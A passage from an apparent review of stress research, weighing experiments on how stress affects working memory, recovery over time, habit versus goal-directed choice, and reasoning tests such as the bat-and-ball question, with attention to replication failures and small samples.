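Given this timeline, the 2025 experiment was a weaker test of the hypothesis than it first appears. The test at 4 minutes fell within the early window, but alpha-amylase had not risen, so the ice water may not have released enough noradrenaline to cause impairment. The test at 24 minutes came just before the late window opens. An n-back lasting several minutes would have run into that window, but a test at 35 minutes would have been much more informative. The results therefore don't support the hypothesis, but they aren't strong evidence against it.

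An older result is harder to reconcile with this hypothesis. The men in Schoofs and colleagues' experiment started the n-back ten minutes after their interview, so they probably did most of it between the two windows, when the hypothesis predicts the least impairment. Yet their impairment was one of the largest in this field.

In *Acute Exposure to the Cold Pressor Stress Impairs Working Memory Functions*, Xin, Gu and colleagues (2020) used a task long enough to cover both windows. 24 women put their feet in ice water for five minutes on one day and in warm water on another. Each time, they rested for three minutes and then spent about 45 minutes on a memory task. On each trial, an arrow pointed left or right, and coloured rectangles flashed on both sides of the screen for a tenth of a second. The women had to remember the tilt of the red rectangles on the side the arrow indicated, ignore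 any green ones, and say 0.9 seconds later whether a red one had changed. After the ice water they were slower and less accurate, and they held fewer items in memory.

About half of the trials came more than 25 minutes after the ice water, roughly a third fell between the windows, and the rest came in the first ten minutes. Because the scores combine all the trials, they can't show whether performance dipped, recovered and dipped again, as the hypothesis predicts. Comparing the eight blocks of trials one by one would be an easy way to find out. The experiment shows that an impairment can be large enough to lower the average over most of an hour. It also casts some doubt on the idea that stress spares simply holding information in memory, since the women never had to update a list, as they would in the n-back.

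The review's hypothesis came after the results it explains, and differences in timing, like the inverted U, can account for almost any mixture of findings in hindsight. Langer (2025) offers a similar explanation in a review of 11 experiments on whether stress affects people's ability to control their emotions. The experiments found harm, benefit or no effect, and Langer proposes that the delay before the test may reconcile them. Both proposals are plausible because the hormones peak at different times. But studies tracing the separate effects of noradrenaline and cortisol on working memory under stress are still lacking, according to the DFG summary. Researchers have found that raising either hormone with drugs can disrupt prefrontal processing, though a drug may not imitate the body's own release very well. Geißler's project, which began in 2024, includes five planned experiments that use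 different kinds of stress to target the two hormones.

### An hour or more later

In the meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues, the impairment of working memory grew by about 0.06 for every ten minutes of delay before the test (p = 0.044). At that rate, a test delayed by an hour would show an impairment 0.36 larger than an immediate test, which seems too much when the average effect is only 0.2. The trend was also no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for how well each study had controlled other influences, so longer delays may simply have been more common in the more careful studies.

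The analysis also can't show whether there are two windows, because Shields and colleagues fitted a straight line, which can't represent an impairment that disappears and comes back. They also measured the delay from the start of the stressor, whereas in the two-window hypothesis the delay is measured from the end. For a 15-minute interview, 25 minutes after the start is only ten minutes after the end.

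Shields and colleagues suggest that the immune system may be responsible if the impairment does grow with time. Stress raises the level of cytokines, molecules immune cells use to signal to one another, and some of these impair working memory. Cytokines peak later than cortisol and take longer to return to normal. An immune response would explain why cortisol given alone does not have the same effect as stress, but the studies in the meta-analysis did not test this explanation.

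Hermans, Henckens, Joëls and Fernández proposed the opposite theory, that thinking recovers after an hour or more and may even improve. *Disrupted upregulation of salience network connectivity during acute stress* describes the first phase, in which noradrenaline and dopamine increase activity in the salience network, a group of brain regions, including the amygdala, that direct attention to whatever seems urgent. According to Pan (2023), imaging studies suggest that cortisol at first adds to this shift, at the expense of the networks that support planning and control. But cortisol also has slower effects, through changes in gene activity, that might reverse the shift and restore control.

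The main evidence for a later benefit comes from giving people cortisol pills. Henckens, van Wingen and colleagues (2011), in *Time-dependent corticosteroid modulation of prefrontal working memory processing*, scanned the brains of 72 young men while they did a working memory task. Some had taken 10 milligrams of cortisol half an hour earlier, some four hours earlier, and the others had taken a placebo. Pan reports that cortisol protected working memory after more than three and a half hours but not after 30 minutes. *Time-dependent effects of cortisol on selective attention and emotional interference* reaches a similar conclusion about attention. Emotional material distracted people more while their cortisol was high, but an earlier rise might help them sustain attention.

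The slow effects of cortisol may help one kind of thinking while dampening the brain activity that supports another. In *Dynamically changing effects of corticosteroids on human hippocampal and prefrontal processing*, 18 men took 20 milligrams of cortisol either 30 minutes or three hours before memorising material in a scanner. The drug reduced the response of the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, after three hours but had no significant effect after 30 minutes.

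None of these men had been stressed, so they had high cortisol without the burst of noradrenaline that normally comes with it. The experiments therefore show that cortisol can have a delayed benefit, but not that people think better four hours after a bad experience. Direct evidence on that question is scarce. In *How the Acute Psychosocial Stress Response Ends*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) classify the research on how the brain and thinking recover as "emerging", meaning that the evidence is limited or mostly indirect. They also say that no one has established a general threshold for counting a person as recovered.

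The duration is hard to establish partly because the body does not recover all at once. Liu and colleagues note that the heart may already be slowing while cortisol is still rising, and before any immune response is detectable. People also reach their peak cortisol at different times, so a single measurement 20 minutes after an interview may be taken while one person's cortisol is rising and another's is falling.

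### Weeks of exam preparation

The best-known evidence that people recover from stress concerns a much longer period. Liston, McEwen and Casey (2009), in *Psychosocial Stress Reversibly Disrupts Prefrontal Processing and Attentional Control*, tested 20 medical students who had spent four weeks preparing for a major exam, and 20 people of similar age, sex and occupation who were under less stress. A questionnaire confirmed that the students felt more stressed than the comparison group.

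In the task, two circular patches of stripes appeared on a screen, each red or green and each moving up or down. If the letter C appeared, the volunteer had to choose the red patch, and if M appeared, the one moving up. The exam group slowed down more than the controls just after the rule changed, and this difference in switch cost had an effect size of about 0.66 (p = 0.04). The exam group was not significantly slower than the controls when the rule stayed the same. It also did as well as the controls in a different part of the task, where volunteers had to override a response learned over the preceding trials. This makes general tiredness a less likely explanation, and the two groups had slept about as long as each other the night before.

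A month after the exam, 15 of the students returned for a second test alongside 15 controls. The difference in switch cost between the groups had almost disappeared (p = 0.96). During the first test, brain scans had shown weaker coordination between the outer, upper part of the prefrontal cortex and other regions involved in attention. This coordination had also mostly returned to normal, although one area lower in the prefrontal cortex still differed between the groups.

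Retesting the same students makes the result more convincing. The researchers had not assigned students to take an exam, so the exam group might have been people who were always slow to switch and found life more stressful for that reason. If so, they should still have been slow a month later. But the team excluded anyone who still reported high stress at the second test. The experiment therefore shows recovery in people who had calmed down, but provides little evidence about those who had not. With 15 people in each group, it could also have missed a lasting difference of moderate size.

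These results concern prolonged stress, because the students did the task without any interview, ice water or other stressor beforehand. Whatever slowed them had built up over weeks. Liston and colleagues think the cause may be physical changes in neurons, based on experiments in which they and others restrained rats repeatedly for 21 days. The branches of neurons in the rats' prefrontal cortex shrank, and some cells lost up to a third of their incoming connections. The rats became worse at shifting attention, and the changes in their neurons reversed after about four weeks without stress. A surge of noradrenaline, by contrast, acts within seconds to minutes, so the students' results don't show how long someone takes to recover from one upsetting hour. The students themselves may have recovered within days of the exam, since the team retested them only after a month.

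Prolonged stress doesn't impair every kind of mental control. *Reduced Hedonic Valuation of Rewards and Unaffected Cognitive Regulation in Chronic Stress* compared 15 Portuguese medical students preparing for their licensing exam with 14 under a normal workload. The stressed students got less pleasure from rewards but showed no loss of cognitive regulation. Cognitive regulation is a different ability from switching between rules, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other. Both are small, and the Portuguese groups also differed in age and years of education.

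### Rumination and repeated stress

Rumination, or going over a bad experience again and again, could prolong acute stress by keeping the threat in mind. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves a stressful evaluation believing they are still being judged. They report that rumination was associated with slower cortisol recovery in studies of women and of depressed adolescents. Cortisol also fell more slowly when experimenters made people ruminate, which is better evidence that rumination slows recovery, rather than just being more common in people who recover slowly anyway.

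Worry and rumination appear to have a small effect on the heart. Heart rate normally varies more from beat to beat when people relax, and a set of meta-analyses from 2026 found somewhat less of this variation in people who were worrying or ruminating. The evidence was stronger for comparisons of the same person at different moments than for comparisons between people, which suggests that what someone is thinking about at the time matters more than whether they are generally a worrier. These studies measured hormones and heartbeats, so they don't show that rumination makes people reason badly for longer. Rumination should extend the late window if that window is real and cortisol causes it, but this is only a prediction.

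Repeated stress has mixed effects on the body. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by von Känel and colleagues in which 21 men took the Trier test three times, a week apart. Their cortisol and blood pressure responses became smaller with repetition. But the level of the cytokine interleukin-6 was raised 45 and 105 minutes after each session, with no clear sign that this response weakened over time. When McInnis and colleagues stressed people on consecutive days, the interleukin-6 response grew while the cortisol response shrank.

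Whether the impairment shrinks with repeated stress may depend on which chemical causes it. If cortisol causes the later impairment, people who face the same stressor every week should gradually become less impaired by it. If cytokines cause it, as Shields and colleagues suggested, people might not improve, even though they feel more used to the experience and have less cortisol in their saliva. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving people a working memory test about 90 minutes after each of several interviews. Liu and colleagues also hypothesize that the effects may accumulate when a new stressor arrives before the body has recovered from the last one. Testing this would require studies that follow people over time.

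Measuring recovery properly would take far more volunteers than any of these experiments had. Suppose the impairment is 0.3 at 35 minutes and has gone by two hours. An experimenter who tested separate groups at each delay would need about 1,400 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the same people at both delays would reduce that number, but they would improve with practice, which might hide the impairment. Repeatedly asking them how they feel is also a problem because, as Liu and colleagues point out, questions about errors and evaluation may prolong the stress.

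The timing evidence comes almost entirely from interviews, ice water, exams and cortisol pills. The experiments described here did not measure how long people reason less well after reading or watching something distressing, so they don't show how long someone would need to pause before returning to such material and thinking normally. For a single interview or a few minutes of ice water, the evidence is compatible with an impairment that lasts most of an hour, but it is too limited to establish when the impairment ends.

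## Whether stress makes people act from habit

The experiments on working memory and switching measured how well stressed people did what they were trying to do. Stress might also make people repeat an action that used to be rewarded, without considering whether they still want the result. For example, someone might set out for the shops on a Saturday and end up driving to the office. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value, and habitual if it continues regardless. They distinguish the two using outcome devaluation, which means making a reward less attractive, often by feeding someone until they are full, and seeing whether that person stops working for it.

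### Chocolate milk and orange juice

Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, gave this test to 80 students who had fasted for at least three hours. About half took the socially evaluated cold pressor test, which involves holding a hand in ice water, and the others held a hand in warm water. The learning task began 20 minutes later, when cortisol was high in the stressed group.

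Each student held thin tubes between the lips, like straws, and chose between two symbols on a screen. On chocolate trials, one symbol brought a millilitre of chocolate milk half the time, peppermint tea a fifth of the time, and otherwise nothing. The other symbol brought only tea, also a fifth of the time. Orange trials worked the same way, with orange juice and a different pair of symbols. On a third kind of trial, the only reward was water, which showed how people chose when they had little to gain. After 75 trials of each kind, which took about half an hour, both groups had learned equally well to prefer the symbols that brought chocolate milk and juice.

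The students then ate either oranges or chocolate pudding until they wanted no more. Those who had eaten oranges now found orange juice much less pleasant but still liked chocolate milk, and the reverse was true for those who had eaten pudding. Stress did not affect these ratings.

Finally, the students chose between the same symbols again, but neither chocolate milk nor juice ever came. If the juice had kept coming, a student full of oranges could have learned to avoid its symbol after one unwelcome mouthful. Without the juice, the student had to remember which symbol had brought it and connect that memory with no longer wanting any. The unstressed students did this and became less likely to choose the symbol for the food they had eaten. The stressed students kept choosing it as before.

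The effect was very large. The test statistic implies that the groups differed by about one standard deviation in how far they turned away from the food they had eaten. That is about the size of the effect on the n-back in Schoofs and colleagues' experiment, and it calls for the same caution because the analysis included only 60 people. Schwabe and Wolf had excluded 13 students who disliked one of the foods and seven, five of them in the stressed group, who never learned to prefer the rewarding symbols.

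Another possible explanation is that stress weakened students' learning of which drink each symbol brought, without strengthening any habit. When the experimenters tested this knowledge afterwards, the stressed students knew less. A student who never learned that a symbol brings orange juice has no reason to avoid that symbol, even when the juice has become unappealing.

### Stress after the learning

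A second experiment, *Socially evaluated cold pressor stress after instrumental learning favors habits* (Schwabe and Wolf, 2010), removed this problem by using the ice water only after students had learned the symbols and eaten their fill. They took the final test 25 minutes after the stressor. The analysis included 51 of the 68 students, 28 of them stressed. Stress could not have affected what they learned, and at the end both groups knew equally well which symbol had brought which drink.

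The stressed students still chose the symbol for the food they had eaten as often as the symbol for the other food. The unstressed students chose the eaten food's symbol less often than before, and the difference between the groups was again about one standard deviation. Among the stressed students, those whose cortisol rose more chose the unwanted food more often (r = 0.57). This is a strong correlation, but it comes from fewer than 30 people and cannot show that cortisol was the cause.

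The effect was briefer than in 2009. It appeared mainly in the first 15 trials of each kind, after which everyone chose more or less at random, presumably because the rewards had stopped. In the first experiment, the stressed students were still choosing the unwanted food in the third block of 15 trials. Schwabe and Wolf suggested that stress before learning interferes with forming a goal-directed action, while stress before the test mainly makes it harder to hold back a response that is no longer useful. They also acknowledged a simpler possibility, that the ice water had distracted people from the task.

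### Two attempts to repeat the result

More than a decade later, a Dutch team, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues, repeated both experiments as exactly as they could in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (2023). They obtained the original materials and advice from Schwabe and registered their methods and predictions in advance. They analysed 80 people in the experiment with stress before learning and 95 in the one with stress afterwards. With these samples, they were very likely to detect an effect as large as the original ones but could have missed an effect half that size.

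In both experiments, the ice water raised blood pressure and cortisol, and people rated it as far more stressful, painful and unpleasant than warm water. People also learned which symbol went with which drink. In the first experiment, 80% of the stressed group and 77.5% of the unstressed group could later name every pairing, so stressed people did not show the poorer knowledge found in 2009.

In the final test, however, stressed and unstressed people behaved alike. Smeets and colleagues' critical hypothesis was that stress would alter how people's choices of the two foods changed after the meal. Their Bayes factors showed that the data were 37 times as likely without this effect as with it in the first experiment, and 155.5 times as likely in the second.

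These numbers do not cleanly refute Schwabe and Wolf's claim that stress moves people away from goal-directed choice. In the Dutch experiments, even the unstressed people showed no clear preference for the food they still wanted. Their choices were not goal-directed, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to reduce. The Bayes factors measure how closely the two groups matched and don't account for whether the test could have revealed a shift.

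Smeets and colleagues suspect that the meal was partly to blame. Their volunteers ate about as much as the German students but ended up much less hungry. On a scale from 0 to 100, average hunger fell from 57 to 8 in the first replication, compared with 64 to 35 in 2009. People who are that full may not want any more food or drink, whatever the flavour. In the first replication, the ratings after the meal did not differ significantly between the drink that matched the meal and the other one.

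This explanation works less well for the second replication. People in that study did rate the drink that matched their meal as less pleasant, by about half a standard deviation, and the difference remained just before the test, but even the unstressed group did not clearly favour the other drink. Something else must have differed between the laboratories, or the goal-directed behaviour of the original control groups was partly luck. The original experiments also excluded about a fifth of their volunteers for disliking the drinks, while the replications excluded only 3% for that reason. The Dutch team worked during the pandemic, which may have changed how students reacted, though the two groups did not differ in cortisol or blood pressure before the stressor.

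The replications therefore weaken the evidence that stress makes people act from habit, but they do not show that it has no such effect. If unstressed people do not reliably choose according to what they want in this task, the task is a poor test of whether stress stops them from doing so. The original findings also have little independent support. Smeets and colleagues mention one earlier close replication that succeeded, but Schwabe and Wolf co-wrote it.

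Another failure to replicate is more informative because it counts directly against the idea that stress abolishes goal-directed behaviour. FORRT's *Socially evaluated cold pressor stress after instrumental learning favors habits*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists an attempt by Buabang and colleagues to replicate the 2010 experiment as failed. According to Smeets and colleagues, the attempt reduced the value of a food through taste aversion rather than by filling people up, and the stressed volunteers still took the food's value into account, which is goal-directed behaviour.

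### Trading cards with aliens

Food is an awkward reward because appetite is hard to control, so Meier, Staresina and colleagues (2022) used points instead in *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning*. Schwabe also worked on this experiment, which comes from the same line of work but used a different task and stressor. Of the 58 volunteers, 30 took the Trier interview and the others had a control procedure without stress.

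The volunteers then played a trading game. On each trial they saw one of two abstract patterns and decided which of two alien tribes to offer it to. Each tribe accepted only one of the patterns and gave a card in return, showing either an object or a scene. One kind of card was worth more points than the other, and every completed trade had a small cost. Volunteers soon learned which tribe to approach, and they eventually chose correctly on 99% of ordinary trials, whether or not they were stressed.

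At the beginning, middle and end of the game, the experimenters made one kind of card worthless for a while. Completing that trade now lost points, because points were still deducted for making it, so volunteers had to avoid the choice that had been right until then. Stressed volunteers avoided the trade as well as the others did in the first two periods. In the last period, they made the losing trade more often (d = 0.685), but only when the worthless card was normally worth more than the other.

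This pattern fits a habit, since people found it hard to abandon the most rewarding and most practised choice. When the stressed volunteers could simply pick a card, with no alien and no cost, they chose the valuable one as reliably as the unstressed volunteers did. So they knew what each card was worth but used that knowledge less when they traded.

The evidence is modest. The effect appeared in only one of the six combinations of card and period, and although it remained significant after correction for multiple tests, the true difference could be from about 0.15 to 1.2. By the time it appeared, cortisol had returned to normal. Meier and colleagues suggest that cortisol's slower effects may be responsible, or that stress early in the task affected learning in ways that showed only later. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment tested neither. It also cannot show how long people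 would remain less flexible after an upsetting event.

The team also examined whether stress weakens thinking about the outcome or strengthens the link between a pattern and a response. The volunteers wore electrodes on the scalp throughout. Using the electrical signals from a separate memory task, the researchers trained one program to recognise whether someone was holding an object or a scene in mind, and another to recognise which alien they were holding in mind. They then applied both programs to the signals recorded during the trading game. By the end of the game, the signals that followed each pattern contained less information about the coming card, and more about which alien to choose, in stressed people than in unstressed people.

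Volunteers tended to make more losing trades if their signals lost more information about the card (a correlation of about 0.48) or gained more information about the alien (0.32). Meier and colleagues conclude that both processes may contribute to habit under stress. The evidence is better for the loss of information about the card, because a stronger signal for the alien does not by itself indicate a habit. A person pursuing a goal also has to think about which alien to approach.

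### Whether the test measures habit

A more basic doubt concerns outcome devaluation itself. The method comes from research on rats, whose habits clearly grow with practice. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then feeds it pellets until it is full, or makes it ill after it eats them, and returns it to the lever. After moderate training, the rat presses less than before. After much longer training, it keeps pressing for food it no longer wants.

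If the human version of the test measures habit, it should also give different results after short and long training. One experiment with 31 people had found this, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to replicate the result. In one of the paper's experiments, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of the screen meant the left wrist would get a shock unless the student pressed the left pedal in time, and a rectangle on the right worked the same way for the right wrist. Some students had six training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student, and checked whether he or she still pressed the pedal that had protected it.

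Students with more practice should have found it harder to stop, but extended training did not produce stronger habits. It also did not do so in a version with loud noise instead of shocks, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat the original experiment. These results matter to stress research whether or not the participants were stressed. If hours of extra practice do not make people fail the test more often, a failure after stress is weak evidence that stress has strengthened a habit. De Wit and colleagues think such failures more probably reflect weaker control by goals, at least in people with compulsive disorders.

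Some people may fail the test, and so be classified as acting from habit, even though they are pursuing a goal. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that feeding someone until full often leaves the reward attractive. A volunteer may want to save the snack for later, or believe that collecting more will count as a better performance. Others may stop eating before they are full because they fear that the experimenter will judge them, or press keys because doing nothing is boring.

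To test this idea, the team replaced snacks with money. The volunteers spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to their pay. Then a message announced a crisis in which one of the two, for instance gold, would reduce their pay. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 71 clearly cut back on the key that would lose them money, and most of the other 36 cut back somewhat. Longer training did not produce more habit-like behaviour, and the proportion who clearly adjusted was higher after three days (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55).

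The people who adjusted least tended to rate the devalued reward as less unpleasant, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood or overlooked the message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments with food and similarly found that the more people's liking for the food had fallen, the more their behaviour changed.

These correlations, between 0.20 and 0.32, are too weak for poor devaluation to explain most of the differences between people. They also do not directly explain the results of Schwabe and Wolf, whose stressed and unstressed students reported similar losses of pleasure in the food they had eaten. But some students may still have wanted the drink even though the group averages were similar, and in samples of 60 and 51, a few more of them in the stressed group would matter. One of the two earlier experiments also reported that people with more emotional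 stress in their lives behaved more habitually. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not find this in their sample, though they measured stress with questionnaires and did not expose anyone to a stressor.

In all these studies, researchers infer a habit when someone's behaviour fails to change, but this can happen for other reasons, such as boredom, forgetfulness or still liking orange juice. Convincing evidence would need to show that the failure increases with practice, or that it occurs only when people have too little time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments of the second kind, in which people gave an old, practised response when they had to answer very quickly but adjusted correctly when they had longer to prepare.

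### Planning two steps ahead

Another method, the two-step task, measures planning directly. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A usually leads to a red screen, perhaps 70% of the time, and otherwise to a blue one. Symbol B usually leads to the blue screen. Each screen offers a choice between two more symbols, each of which may pay out a coin. Each symbol's chance of paying out drifts slowly over the session, so people have to keep learning.

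A woman who chooses A may land unexpectedly on the blue screen, pick a symbol there and win a coin. If she repeats whatever was rewarded, she will choose A again. If she plans, she will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead back to the blue screen, where she won the coin. After an ordinary trial, in which A led to the red screen and a coin, she would choose A again under either strategy. Researchers therefore look at the choices people make after the unusual transitions, over a few hundred trials, to estimate how much each person relies on planning. They call planning "model-based" because it uses a mental model of where each choice leads, and repetition "model-free".

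Planning in this task is not identical to sensitivity to devaluation, although researchers often treat them as two signs of the same ability. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* set out to link them, using a version of the food task with chocolate milk and tomato juice. The woman who returns to A is responding to a reward she has just received, whereas a habit in the strict sense continues after the reward has lost its appeal. If stress reduces planning in the two-step task, it changes how people use what they know, which does not require a long-practised response.

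According to the summary by Smeets and colleagues, Otto and colleagues (2013) found that stress reduced planning, but only in people with low working-memory capacity. This fits the task, because a person choosing B in the example has to keep in mind where the coin came from and which symbol usually leads there. Someone who can hold several items in mind at once may be able to lose a little capacity under stress and still plan, while someone already near the limit falls back on repeating what worked.

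The same pattern has appeared with outcome devaluation. Smeets and colleagues cite an experiment by Quaedflieg and colleagues in which stress made choices more habitual only in people who had low working memory beforehand. The finding is more credible because it has appeared in people with low working memory on two different tasks. However, the second experiment came from researchers who also worked on the Dutch replications, so it is independent of Schwabe's laboratory but not of the Dutch group.

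Radenbach and colleagues (2015) found that acute stress impaired planning only in combination with chronic stress, meaning stress that had gone on for a long time in people's lives. A rat study by Dias-Ferreira and colleagues, described by Schwabe and Wolf, suggests a possible reason. Chronic stress made the rats respond more habitually. It also shrank parts of the prefrontal cortex and of the inner striatum, which support goal-directed action, and enlarged the outer striatum, which supports habits. People whose brains had changed in a similar way might be less able to keep planning under new stress, but the rat study does not show that this happened in Radenbach's volunteers.

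In another experiment, by Smeets and other colleagues, only people with a strong cortisol response acted more from habit. Different experiments have therefore found the effect only in people with low working memory, only in those with chronic stress, or only in those with high cortisol. All three conditions could matter, but the more conditions researchers examine, the more likely they are to find one that seems to matter by chance. The evidence is strongest for low working memory, because it mattered in two tasks and there is independent evidence that stress impairs working memory.

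### From snacks to stock answers

The evidence for the strong claim, that stress switches people from goals to habits, is weak. It comes mainly from two small experiments in one laboratory, and two larger attempts to repeat them failed to produce the goal-directed behaviour that stress was supposed to remove. It is more plausible that some stressed people make less use of what they know about the consequences of their choices, particularly if they have little working memory to spare. The results of Meier and colleagues and of Otto and colleagues fit this weaker claim, which does not require that stress also strengthens habits. The impairment may be largely the same one that appears in the n-back task. Its size cannot yet be estimated reliably, because the published effects range from about one standard deviation to zero.

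These experiments differ greatly from situations in which someone answers a question by rote. A benefits adviser, for example, might have told hundreds of callers that they qualify for a payment. When today's caller mentions a detail that disqualifies her, the adviser, shaken by an earlier call, gives the usual answer. This resembles the last period of the trading game in one respect, which is that a familiar cue prompts a practised response and the adviser does not use the knowledge needed to correct it.

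In outcome devaluation, however, the action still leads to the same result, but the person no longer wants it. The adviser still wants to give the right answer, but his usual reply is no longer right. He has to notice that the facts have changed, which outcome devaluation doesn't test. The card-sorting game is closer to his situation, because the player always wants to sort correctly and has to abandon a rule that has stopped working. But there is little evidence that stress makes people worse at the game.

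The amount of practice also differs. Schwabe and Wolf's students had used their symbols for half an hour, while a professional may have given the same answer for years. If long practice strengthens human habits, laboratory results could lead us to underestimate how often experienced people answer from habit. But nobody has yet shown with these tasks that extra practice has this effect, so an overestimate is equally possible. Experts may notice an unusual detail because they have seen so many ordinary cases.

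Mistakes also matter less in the laboratory. A student who clicks on the symbol for orange juice during the final test receives no juice and loses nothing, so the student has little reason to think carefully. The trading game is better in this respect because a wrong choice loses points, but a lost point matters little compared with a wrong answer that someone will act on. A quick, intuitive answer to a reasoning problem also need not be a habit, since it may occur to a person who has never seen the problem before.

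A more direct experiment would be fairly easy to design. People could spend several weeks answering routine enquiries, most of which have the same correct reply, and then receive a few in which one detail makes that reply wrong. Half would take the Trier interview first. If stress makes people answer from habit, the stressed group should give the old reply to the altered enquiries more often than the others, but do as well on the ordinary ones. Comparing people with one week and six weeks of practice would show whether the mistakes came from habit. Giving everyone either ten seconds or two minutes to answer would show whether extra time prevents them.

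## Reasoning problems and choices under stress

The experiments on memory, switching and habit mostly used short trials that a person can get right in a second or two. Many real questions take several steps, and people can get them wrong by stopping too early. In 1987, Keinan tested whether stress makes people stop too early. The 101 student volunteers, 59 women and 42 men, solved multiple-choice analogies on a computer. An invented example is "bird is to nest as bee is to what?", with "flower", "honey" and "hive" among the options. Someone who has not yet read "hive" may settle for "flower".

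Students threatened with an electric shock were more likely than unthreatened students to answer before they had considered every option, even though neither group had a time limit. The threatened students also looked through the options in a less systematic order.

The way students searched was related to whether their answers were correct, so it is plausible that stress lowers accuracy by cutting the search short. The correlation does not prove this, because students who are good at analogies may also be more methodical. Stopping early also does no harm when the best option happens to come first and the student recognises it. The clearest finding is therefore about how people searched, and it is less certain that stress led to more wrong answers.

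Keinan also compared students who could control the stressor with students who could not, and found no difference in their performance. Datta and Arnsten's account of how uncontrollable stress affects the prefrontal cortex suggests that the second group might perform worse. But with 101 students divided among three conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

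### Stress and time pressure

Many stressful situations also leave people short of time. A deadline makes people less accurate even when they are calm, because they complete fewer steps before they have to answer. If an experiment compares stressed people working to a deadline with calm people working at their own pace, researchers cannot separate the effect of stress on accuracy from the effect of the deadline.

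Separating the effects of stress from those of a deadline takes four conditions: calm or stressed, each with and without a deadline. Suppose that calm people get 80% of problems right with unlimited time and 70% with a deadline, while stressed people get 79% and 60%. The deadline alone lowers accuracy by 10 points, stress alone lowers it by one, and another nine points are lost only when people face both. Comparing only calm people without a deadline and stressed people with one could make stress seem responsible for all 20 points. In this example, removing the deadline would recover 19 of them, even if people stayed stressed.

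*Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025) reports an experiment in which each of 42 university students made decisions both after the Trier interview and in a control condition. The decisions had objectively right answers, so the researchers could measure their quality without guessing what each student wanted.

A typical problem of this kind is like packing a bag. The person sees eight items, each with a weight and a value, and has up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. In a smaller case, the limit is 10 kilograms and the target is $19. One item weighs 7 kilograms and is worth $13, and two others weigh 5 kilograms each and are worth $10 and $9. Someone who starts with the most valuable item has no room for anything else and may conclude that the target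 is out of reach, but the other two items together weigh 10 kilograms and are worth $19. Eight items allow 256 combinations, too many for anyone to check in 40 seconds, so people have to decide which ones to try and when to give up, much as Keinan's students did.

Higher cortisol was associated with poorer decisions and a stronger feeling of time pressure. Yet in *How does stress affect decision making?*, an Open Forum article for general readers, the researchers wrote that stress had little or no effect on the quality of decisions without time pressure, which is a narrower claim than the title of their paper suggests.

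Stress itself may make people feel hurried, so that they give up on a problem while there is still time left. Keinan's results suggest that some hurrying happens without a deadline, since the threatened students stopped early although nothing was rushing them. Telling people that they have plenty of time might not help much if stress is the cause, but a longer deadline should help a great deal if the deadline is. The two explanations are hard to tell apart unless experimenters vary the deadline, and 42 students are too few to rule out a small effect of stress alone.

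### Answers that come to mind too quickly

The cognitive reflection test measures how well people resist a wrong answer that comes to mind first. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2016), the researcher Gideon Nave put this question to his host, who said 10 cents, the answer most people give first. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the price of the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20.

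The original test has two more questions of the same type. In one, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and people must work out how long 100 machines take to make 100. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, but the tempting answer is 100. In the last question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake on day 47, though many people think of day 24.

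Margittai, Nave and colleagues (2016), in *Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking*, randomly assigned 83 men to four groups before giving them this test. One group took 20 milligrams of hydrocortisone, which is cortisol in drug form. Another took 20 milligrams of yohimbine, which increases noradrenaline activity. A third took both drugs, and the last took only a placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew who had taken what. The men did the test on paper between 45 and 75 minutes after swallowing the pills.

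The men who took cortisol scored lower than those who did not (p = 0.025). The test statistic implies a difference of about half a standard deviation, with a plausible range from just under 0.1 to just under 1. If scores on the three questions had a standard deviation of one, the men who took cortisol would have answered about half a question fewer correctly on average. Yohimbine made no detectable difference, alone or combined with cortisol.

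Cortisol reduced the share of correct answers and increased the share of tempting wrong ones, such as "ten cents", while other wrong answers were about as common with cortisol as without. Margittai and colleagues concluded that cortisol pushes people towards intuitive thinking and does not simply make them worse at arithmetic. This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.002 suggests. The calculation treated every answer as independent, although each man gave up to three, and a man who falls for one of these questions is more likely to fall for the others. Only about 30 of the 249 possible answers were neither correct nor the tempting one, which is too few to show whether cortisol also caused other kinds of mistake.

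The main result is fragile too. With about 40 men on cortisol and 40 not, only a difference of roughly 0.44 or more could be significant, so the estimate may well be too large. When the team adjusted for two traits that happened to correlate with test scores, the p-value rose to 0.045. They did not measure working memory or mathematical ability, which could have differed by chance between groups this small despite random assignment.

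The experiment shows that cortisol can make people more prone to tempting errors, but, as Margittai and colleagues acknowledged, it leaves open whether a natural stressor does the same. The men on cortisol did not feel any more stressed than the others. Nobody was judging them or about to hurt them, and they had no worrying thoughts to distract them from the questions. The team also points out that a drug can raise cortisol higher than a natural stressor would, which is likely at this dose. The men who took both drugs came a little closer to a natural stress response, though without its usual timing.

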